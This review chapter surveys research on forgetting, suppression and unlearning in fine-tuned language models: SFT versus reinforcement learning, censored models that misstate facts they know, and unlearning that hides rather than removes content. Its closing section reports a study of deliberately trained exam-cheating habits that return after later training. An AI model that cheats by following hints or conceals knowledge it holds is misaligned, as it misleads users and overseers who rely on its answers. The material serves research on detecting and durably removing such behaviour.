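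Similarity predicted the size of the loss. In tests with 10,000 places, the researchers mixed names and codes in different proportions and measured how closely the base model's hidden states for them resembled those for real cities. As this similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.71, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points. Their explanation also uses a simplified memory:

change in an old fact's score for an answer = (push toward that answer) × (overlap of the two keys)

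Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece. The "I don't know" result is compatible with this account too, because a model that gives the same reply to every unknown question doesn't have to store new pairs of places and countries.

Kaplan and colleagues call the result forgetting, but they allow that some of it may be weaker recall rather than lost facts. There is some evidence for weaker recall. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) reports that worked examples in the prompt narrow the gap between models trained on unknown facts and models trained on known ones. In the OLMo 2 test, which drew its real products from the same collection of questions that Kaplan and colleagues used, removing one direction from each update restored most of the old facts.

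However, interference between individual facts also causes the lasting erosion in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. The invented places and real cities in Kaplan and colleagues' test also shared a pool of answers, a condition that favored erosion over a reversible collapse. Removing the largest direction from their models' updates would help show how much of the 15-point loss is reversible.

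### Keeping known facts within reach

For developers who want a model to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, which teaches it the format, and freeze a copy. They then train the model on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can train only its attention layers. A model trained this way kept 93% of the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones.

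Both methods also worked on ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only in passing. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, plain SFT lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. However, attention-only training lost some of the improvement in answer quality.

Another option is to remove unfamiliar claims from the training examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) quizzed the base version of Qwen3 4B on the claims in 3,468 instruction examples. They then rewrote the answers to leave out the claims the model couldn't recall consistently, which were about a fifth of the factual claims. When they asked the resulting models about 500 real subjects, sources supported 84.2% of their claims, compared with 76.6% after ordinary SFT.

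Part of this improvement came from caution. The model made fewer supported claims (6,157 compared with 8,059), and when asked for 500 biographies it refused 252 times instead of 4. Caution doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a milder filter based on the model's confidence in each claim raised the share to 81.2% with no refusals and no drop in supported claims. But these tests measure false claims of every kind, including those about subjects the model never knew, so they can't show how many known facts it kept.

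Practice protects the facts that a developer includes in the training data, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* showed with gene terms. The comparison was small, with 22 known terms in the training data and 21 outside it, so the 95% confidence interval for the 90% reduction in losses runs from 68% to 97%. The study counted a term as lost after the model's first wrong answer, so some losses may have been temporary.

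Repeating some old facts during training can also protect the others, but mainly from the temporary loss. In the simplified memory studied in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, repeating 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy that the rest reached during training from 17% to 50%. Their accuracy at the end of training was 62%, compared with 54% without repetition.

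## Suppression and erasure: hiding a fact and removing it

Developers sometimes want a model to stop producing content it learned in pretraining. Training that achieves this may remove the content from the weights or leave it there. An experiment from November 2026 tracked both processes in the same model and found that the model stopped using the content long before losing it.

### A grammar with half its rules missing

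*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* studies a small transformer pretrained on 16-token strings from an artificial grammar. Each string has a hidden tree above it, in which a top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels. The symbols at each level are drawn from a set of 24, and each symbol has six possible expansions that are interchangeable, much as "begin" and "commence" are in English.

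The researchers then fine-tuned the model on strings that used only three of the six expansions of each symbol. The other three were absent from this text but not marked as wrong. Next-token training still makes them less likely, because it lowers the probability of whatever doesn't occur.

The researchers let the model write its own strings to see what it did with the missing rules. The share of expansions that used a missing rule soon fell from about half to almost zero. The lowest rules in the tree disappeared from its output first. With three expansions left, each level took about 1.7 times (√3) as long as the one below it. The researchers' theory only partly explains this pattern.

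To test whether the model still understood the missing rules, the researchers took a string built from the remaining rules, replaced one expansion with a missing synonym, and compared the model's hidden states for the two versions. The states are nearly identical if the model treats the expansions as synonyms. They stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps after the model had stopped using the missing rules. During that time, the model could also predict the end of a string almost as well as possible when earlier parts used missing rules.

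When the researchers gave the model the first half of a string that used the missing rules, it interpreted that half correctly but still almost always continued with permitted rules. A model can therefore fail to respond to hints even though its representations are intact. In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, four worked examples were enough to restore most of the lost trivia answers.

### What halving the learning rate does

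The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets how far each weight moves in one step. With Adam, the training algorithm used here, a weight moves by roughly η whatever the size of the gradient. If every step pushes it the same way, it has moved a distance of about η · t after t steps. If the direction varies at random, many of the steps cancel out and the distance is only about η · √t. The number of steps it takes to move a distance d is therefore

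steady push: t ≈ d / η

random steps: t ≈ d² / η²

Suppression follows the first formula, and erosion of the representations follows the second. Suppose that, at a given learning rate, suppression takes 1,000 steps and erosion takes 100,000. Halving the rate doubles the steps needed for suppression to 2,000 and quadruples the steps needed for erosion to 400,000. A developer who halves the rate and trains for twice as long therefore gets the same suppression but moves the model only half as far toward erosion.

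The researchers confirmed both relationships over a tenfold range of learning rates. Their explanation is that the training text steadily lowers the probability of the missing rules but, on average, has no effect on the representations, which erode because each batch of text is a random sample, so each update adds noise, which accumulates. To check this, they changed the training so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of missing rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations eroded along the same curve as before.

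Two ways of constraining the weights changed the erosion but had almost no effect on the suppression. Weight decay, which is common in language model training, shrinks every weight toward zero by a fraction η · λ at each step, where λ sets its strength. It takes about 1/(η · λ) steps to move the weights a long way, which is 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken to erode the representations, they eroded sooner. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero delayed the erosion if the pull was weak and prevented it for the whole run if the pull was strong. Two models could therefore avoid the missing rules equally well even if only one of them still represents those rules.

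### A model that stops writing French

An artificial grammar is much more regular than a natural language, and the model that learned it had only 12.6 million parameters. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model, pretrained on documents that mixed English and French sentences and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model began to write much less French well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

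They tested whether the model still understood French by comparing its hidden states for French sentences and for shuffled versions of the same sentences. A model that no longer understands a language represents the two alike, and this model began to do so only after about step 100.

The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in the fine-tuning and trained them on mixed text again. A copy from step 100 recovered its French almost at once, but copies from step 1,000 onward needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English. By then the model had trained on English-only text equal to about 1% of its pretraining text, and its French was close to erased. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore do more than hide what a model has learned, at least in a very small model and for something as large as a language.

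Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases. They suggest that when abilities a language model seemed to have lost can be recovered, its training stopped between the two timescales. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the slower timescale in a large model after ordinary post-training.

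### Toxic text after DPO

RLHF and DPO also keep a model near its starting point, though they penalize changes in its output probabilities rather than in its weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO made GPT-2 Medium, an early 24-layer OpenAI model, less toxic. They found that DPO hardly changed the model's weights, and they suspect that the penalty on output changes is the reason.

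In each layer, a component called the MLP adds the following sum to the hidden state x:

Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely. The vector kᵢ determines which inputs x activate it, because the function σ returns a value close to zero or below unless x points in a direction similar to kᵢ. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for the vectors vᵢ closest to it in direction. Many of these made insults and swearwords more likely.

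They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of neutral and toxic continuations. On 1,199 provocative prompts, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors and their triggers hardly changed, but tiny changes across the earlier layers together moved the hidden state x away from the triggers, so the toxic vectors contributed less to the output. When the researchers made seven of the triggers more sensitive, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

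*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes how much of the improvement this explains. Researchers gave the toxic neurons of several pretrained models the activity they have after DPO and changed nothing else. This achieved between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues' test with more sensitive triggers shows that the toxic vectors still work. But the same change would probably make an untuned model more toxic too, so the test can't show that DPO works mainly by avoiding those vectors. The two studies disagree about how suppression happens, but neither found that DPO had removed the toxic vectors.

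### Censored models

Toxicity is a way of speaking, but developers have trained Chinese models not to state certain facts. No researcher set up this censorship for an experiment. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors than the others, and these differences were smaller on less sensitive questions.

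In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models know the facts they misstate. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They selected 100 that Qwen3 32B answered especially inaccurately, then used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. As a reference, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and had another model check those facts.

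Qwen3 32B and a smaller model, Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking, usually gave false or evasive answers to questions about censored topics but sometimes answered correctly. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model stated 26% of the reference facts. Casademunt and colleagues then trained it on examples of honest answers, none of them about the censored topics, and it stated 73%. The examples can't have taught it the additional facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

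Some changes to the prompt also drew out more facts, and the best ones worked on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated false answers. A model with 8 billion parameters may never have learned the facts that were still missing, so they aren't necessarily hidden.

The censored models could also identify many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, each model judged it nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. But when asked directly to admit to any inaccuracies, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

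A model could do well on this test by recognizing official-sounding phrases, without comparing the answer to what it has learned. Linear probes provide some evidence against this explanation. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on identical statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, so the statements' wording could not distinguish the two conditions. The probes still separated true answers on the censored topics from false ones, though in Qwen3 32B they did this less well than the model did when asked directly.

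### Could the false answers come from pretraining?

A model might also have learned false claims from its pretraining text. State media publish a great deal online for free, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that they account for 17.8% of web data in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave a model additional pretraining on Chinese state media, and its answers about Chinese politics became more favorable.

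A model trained on two versions of an event may produce either, even if nobody trained it to hide the other. Davidson and colleagues' models confirmed both the old and the new answer. An occasional correct answer from Qwen3 therefore shows that it has encoded the fact, but not that developers suppressed it.

The models' judgments of their own answers are better evidence of suppression. If a model had learned the official version as true, it should have rated that version as accurate. Refusals also point to post-training, because they are rare in pretraining text.

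DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's output, and Casademunt and colleagues found that it gave false answers much less often than R1. This result is harder to interpret, because the difference might come from Llama's pretraining text or from training data that included few of R1's answers on political subjects. A more direct test would put the same 90 questions to the base versions of the Qwen3 models, in a format that suits them. If the base models answered more accurately, post-training would be responsible for the decline.

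R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can also check the reasoning for content missing from the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve requests produced an error message or an empty reply, probably because of a filter outside the model. On another 72 topics, R1's reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its answer contained none. The prompt already included these keywords, so R1 could have repeated them without knowing anything about the events. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training text, post-training or filters caused the omissions.

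### Relearning tests

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that other developers fine-tuned on factual answers to the suppressed questions. These versions refuse less often and can still reason. But the new training supplied the answers, so this doesn't show that R1 had already learned them.

The same problem affects any relearning test, in which researchers train a model again on content it may have lost and measure how much training it needs to produce that content. If the content is still in the weights, the model should need less training than one that never learned it. Without that comparison, a correct answer after training is weak evidence that the content was still there, because the training could have taught it afresh.

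Slow relearning can be a sign of strong suppression rather than erasure, even when a new model learns the same material faster. In the grammar experiment, the model took longer and longer to relearn the missing rules while its representations of them were still intact, because it first had to undo increasingly strong suppression. The model always took longer to relearn the lowest rules in the tree than a new model took to learn them from scratch.

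In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrain the model on one group of facts and test it on another that can't be guessed from the first, so the retraining doesn't teach the facts they test. Zheng and colleagues similarly separate the two groups in their test for spurious forgetting.

Deeb and Roger used the test to evaluate unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content from a finished model. Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model that has fully unlearned the date should end up with weights that are not predictably different. In mathematical terms,

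I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights after it, and I is the amount of information that one carries about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the second group of facts as evidence.

In one of their tests, they used three methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of 785 events from the twentieth century. They then retrained it on multiple-choice questions about 628 of the events, tested it on the other 157, and calculated

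recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods.

Guessing slightly inflates the recovery rate. If the original model gets 80% of the questions right, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model gets about 70% right. But guessing among four options would get 25% right, which counts as a recovery rate of 31%. Measured from that 25% baseline, the unlearned model has regained about 45 of the 55 points between guessing and the original score, or 83%, so most of the facts had still survived.

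As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so retraining on some birth years taught it very little about the rest.

They also taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, only slightly above chance. These facts were much easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. The result comes from a single dataset, but it's a reason to be cautious about experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning and draw conclusions about facts learned in pretraining.

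A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tested a deliberately difficult case, training a model to hide the birth years of some people but still give those of others. They designed the training so that the hidden years stayed in the weights. Accuracy on the hidden years rose from 35% before retraining to 83% after, so the test worked here, though a natural case might be harder.

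Other work also suggests that unlearning suppresses facts more than it removes them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors still gave the right name about 90% of the time when the prompt included the beginning of the answer, a test similar to Calderon and colleagues' completion task. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that changing hidden states brought back unlearned facts in several languages, and concludes that unlearning looks more like suppression than removal. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, true forgetting in large language models is still an open challenge.

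Unlearned content can even return after training on something unrelated. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers two possible explanations. Unlearning may change the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it, or the unrelated material may share representations with the unlearned content, so that training on the former strengthens both.

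### When prompts fail and a little training works

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts content as erased if nothing done at the time of answering, such as changing the prompt, brings it back, even if retraining would. Some common unlearning methods do erase content under this definition, although a little fine-tuning can restore part of it. The definition suits a model that people can use only through a company's website better than one with public weights, which anyone can train further.

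An experiment on mathematical reasoning shows how far the two definitions can diverge. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5 9B Base on the model's own correct solutions to competition problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of new problems. After 20 updates of instruction tuning at a high learning rate, the second copy still solved 94.7%, but the first copy's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 59.3%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems but with a new solution at each repeat, had no such drop, so the cause was repetition of the same texts.

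When Sheikh prompted the damaged model to continue whenever it stopped too early, the model closed only 41% of its gap with the second copy. Sheikh had decided in advance to count a result this poor as lost competence. But five updates of reasoning training, using 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap.

Those examples were about mathematics, so they might have retaught the skill. Sheikh therefore trained the damaged model on chat responses that showed how to reason before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these responses also closed 98% of the gap. Most of the model's ability had survived, though the prompts Sheikh tried did not restore it. Sheikh calls this suppression, but it's closer to a loss of access because the instruction data didn't reward failing at mathematics.

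The training method made recovery more likely. Sheikh used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The base model's ability to solve the problems therefore remained in the original weights. Training that changes all the weights could do more lasting damage.

### Removing content after training or before it

Developers can filter content out of the pretraining text instead of trying to remove it from a finished model, which leaves the model with little or none of it to suppress. But they must decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and any filter will miss some documents and discard useful ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared the two approaches, using medicine as a harmless test subject. They pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters after removing the most medical fifth of the text, then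 measured how much medical text each model needed in later training to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model that was only filtered needed just 0.10 million tokens, perhaps because much of what it had to learn was the style of medical papers and not medicine itself. Adding unlearning after pretraining raised this only to 0.15 million, but a model trained during pretraining to predict medical text poorly needed 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as much as the model that had never seen the removed documents, so the slower learning must reflect active suppression as well as missing knowledge.

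## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: which loses more

Developers can often teach a model the same task either with example answers, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or with rewards, called reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2025 found that SFT damaged the model's other abilities much more than reinforcement learning did. Both examine how far training moves the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

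### Two fully correct models

For two probability distributions p and q over possible answers y, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows as p puts more weight on answers that are unlikely under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a base model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C are both correct. Training could remove A and keep the proportions of the other two, so that B has 75% and C has 25%. The divergence of this model from the base model is

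0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.1) ≈ 0.92 nats

Training on labels that are always C would also make the model fully correct, but the divergence would be much larger, at ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats, because the model would stop giving another correct answer.

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve the base model's relative preferences among correct answers because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose the base model gives about six As, three Bs and one C in ten attempts, and only B and C are correct. If training reinforces only correct answers, it reinforces B three times as often as C. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the one that keeps this three-to-one ratio is closest to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning instead copies the preferences of whoever wrote the examples.

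The figures above are for KL(tuned ‖ base), and reversing the order changes them. KL(base ‖ tuned) weights each answer by how often the base model gave it, so it is infinite if the tuned model never gives A. If each tuned model keeps a 1% chance of every answer it would otherwise drop, KL(base ‖ tuned) is about 2.09 nats for the model that keeps the proportions and 3.25 for the one that favors C.

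### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Stronger models wrote the solutions used for SFT in math and chemistry. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

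The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the models learned the new task. SFT models that learned it equally well lost much more, especially in math. The trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the benchmark scores was no better when they repeated the SFT experiment on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

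To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small image network with five variants of SFT and reinforcement learning, running each about 500 times. The network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It could answer with any odd digit for an odd image and any even digit for an even one, so there were many ways to be fully correct. The researchers measured forgetting on a different task, recognizing items of clothing.

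KL(base ‖ tuned), measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. KL(tuned ‖ base) accounted for 93%, and measures of how much the weights changed accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL(base ‖ tuned) accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the image network to test whether SFT itself caused the forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and after SFT on those labels it forgot even less than after reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

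Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model closest to the base model. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's Razor. Neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions, and the proof measures closeness by KL(tuned ‖ base), although KL(base ‖ tuned) predicted forgetting slightly better. The proof also doesn't explain why a large change in answers about chemistry should affect answers on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism.

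Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means identical. So SFT probably did more than change the format of the answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT also disrupted more of the same Qwen model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did when each was used to train it to answer science questions, though the model learned the task faster with SFT.

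### Learning from the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and GRPO on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy across a math test, two safety tests, and the two tasks the model was not trained on.

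The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
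| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These differences are large, but they provide little evidence about whether models lose factual knowledge. MMLU is the only test that mainly measures such knowledge, so when MMLU is the new task, the loss is measured only on tests that mainly measure other things. A lower safety score means the model complies with more harmful requests, which it can do without forgetting anything.

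Chen and colleagues then found that reinforcement learning protects a model from forgetting because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers that the model generates itself during training. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama models learned IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned the tasks less well but also forgot little.

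Shenfeld and colleagues, using a different approach, also concluded that learning from wrong answers isn't what protects a model from forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers protected it about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

The answers also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and the model still forgot a great deal. When they collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task about as well as with ordinary SFT. Collecting answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

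The failure with old answers is surprising, because a model's own correct answers are the fully correct target closest to its starting behavior. In the example with A, B and C, those answers would include three Bs for every C. Yet the models trained on them moved a long way. When Llama 3.2 1B learned IFEval, its divergence from the starting model was 52.4 after SFT on its own answers and 2.6 after GRPO. This may be because the researchers sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, which could push a model toward those particular wordings. Repeating the same texts also made mathematical ability fragile in Sheikh's experiment.

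Divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting here than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across the two smallest models. After learning MMLU from its own answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it learned from the larger model's answers instead, its divergence was higher, at 9.2, but it lost less, at 11.9 points. A small divergence on the new task therefore does not guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities.

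### A theory of old and new answers

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a model that gives old kinds of answers with probability β and new kinds with probability 1 − β. Suppose it already produces both kinds perfectly and they don't overlap. If SFT uses only new answers, its loss is

ln( 1 / (1 − β) )

This is 0.69 when β is 50%, 0.11 when β is 10%, and zero only when the old answers have disappeared, so training eliminates them even though the model can still represent them perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this mass forgetting. It resembles loss of access more than erasure, since the old component is intact but the model no longer uses it.

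For reinforcement learning, the analysis assumes a target that keeps a share α of old answers. The loss is then lowest when β equals α, so the old answers survive. Learning the new answers also barely disturbs the old ones if the two are far apart. The bound on the disturbance contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between old and new answers relative to their spread. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

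Much of this result follows from the assumption that the target includes the old behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan relate that target to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use a penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that the penalty mattered little. The theory shows what happens when an objective protects old behavior, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning also causes so little forgetting without that protection.

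The theory also explains the effects of replay, or mixing old examples into the training. If a tenth of the SFT data is old, the model ends up giving old answers a tenth of the time. In reinforcement learning, replay makes it less likely that a batch will contain no old answers by chance. If only 1% of a model's answers are of the old kind, about 53% of batches of 64 answers contain none of them, and training on those batches does not account for the old behavior. Drawing an average of a tenth of each batch from old answers reduces the share of batches without any to less than 0.1%.

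A teacher's style can cause forgetting too. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, note that "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are equally correct replies to 2 + 2. SFT teaches the model which of these the teacher prefers, while a reward for correctness scores them equally. They prove that, in a simplified classifier, learning such preferences can cause errors on a task the model had mastered, even if every example is correct. Reinforcement learning causes no errors in the same setting. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preferences about style, unlike any real chatbot.

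### Reinforcement learning can forget too

Harmon and colleagues compared public reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning had no systematic advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Their comparison is less controlled than the 2025 experiments but closer to how developers train models.

The two results may be compatible, because the damage from SFT depends heavily on the training settings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT keeps a model fairly close to its starting point with LoRA or with a moderate learning rate and duration. Developers who release a model have probably chosen settings that keep its general benchmark scores high, which could hide much of the difference between SFT and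 reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that process both images and text on a series of five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that some previous studies missed this because they used older public datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining and could therefore retain more easily.

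They also explain why the usual penalty for drifting doesn't help much. It measures divergence on prompts from the new task, but forgetting happens on prompts from old ones. For answers of up to H tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

change in old-task score ≤ √( (H / 2) · average divergence per token on the old task )

For answers of 100 tokens, guaranteeing a change below 10 percentage points requires an average divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per token. A low divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee this unless the two tasks are similar. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that removing the penalty made little difference to performance.

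Chen and colleagues saw forgetting in a simulation when the correct new answers were very different from anything the model already produced. On-policy data may protect a model best when the model can already do some of the new task.

### The alignment tax

The experiments so far rewarded models for correct answers. RLHF instead rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, which could include a confident error or agreement with a mistaken user. If people preferred the wrong answer A in the earlier example, a model could earn a high reward and stay close to the base model by giving A more often.

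The alignment tax, InstructGPT's loss of benchmark performance, arose during RLHF. With the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in to reduce it, the model maximizes, in simplified form,

reward − β · (drift from the starting model) + γ · ln p_new(pretraining text)

where γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. This is a form of replay. It worked better than increasing β, as one would expect if a penalty on new prompts does little to protect old abilities. Some scores for reading comprehension and translation still remained below those of GPT-3.

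Another remedy needs no old data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues average the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after

When *a* is between 0 and 1, the model loses some of the reward but recovers some of the lost abilities. In the paper's experiments, this simple method offered a better trade-off than the alternatives.

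More recent evidence on preference training is mixed. *CapTrack* found that DPO did much less damage than SFT, even though DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers. But in *RL's Razor*, SimPO, an offline method that also learns from preferred and rejected answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The results might differ because SimPO, unlike DPO, doesn't refer back to the starting model's probabilities, though the two studies also used different tasks and data. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a reward model trained on human preferences, so the low forgetting they found may not carry over to RLHF.

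### Preserving what developers want to remove

A method that disturbs a model less might also leave more unwanted content in place. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bad habits deliberately trained into models. In one experiment, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 4B learned to cheat on exam questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 questions containing such hints. SFT trained the models on well-reasoned correct answers, while GRPO rewarded the right answer and penalized the one in the hint.

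They also introduced PEARL, a version of GRPO that makes the model continue some of its old cheating answers from partway through and rewards it if it still reaches the right answer. In the table, a hint made the original GPT-OSS 20B switch from a correct answer to the wrong one 26.1% of the time, and 70.3% of the time once the model had learned to cheat.

| When tested | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
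| Right after removal | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 new examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

SFT and ordinary GRPO suppressed the habit of following hints almost equally well, and the habit returned at almost the same rate after either method. In Qwen3 4B, however, GRPO failed to suppress it. The model still followed the hint 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. When GRPO came after one pass of SFT, the model followed the hint 1.3% of the time.

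GRPO compares four answers to the same question, so the model learns little if it cheats in all of them. SFT doesn't have this problem because the examples supply the right answer. The same problem would arise if a model had learned a false claim so firmly that it never gave the true answer, because there would be no correct answer to reward.

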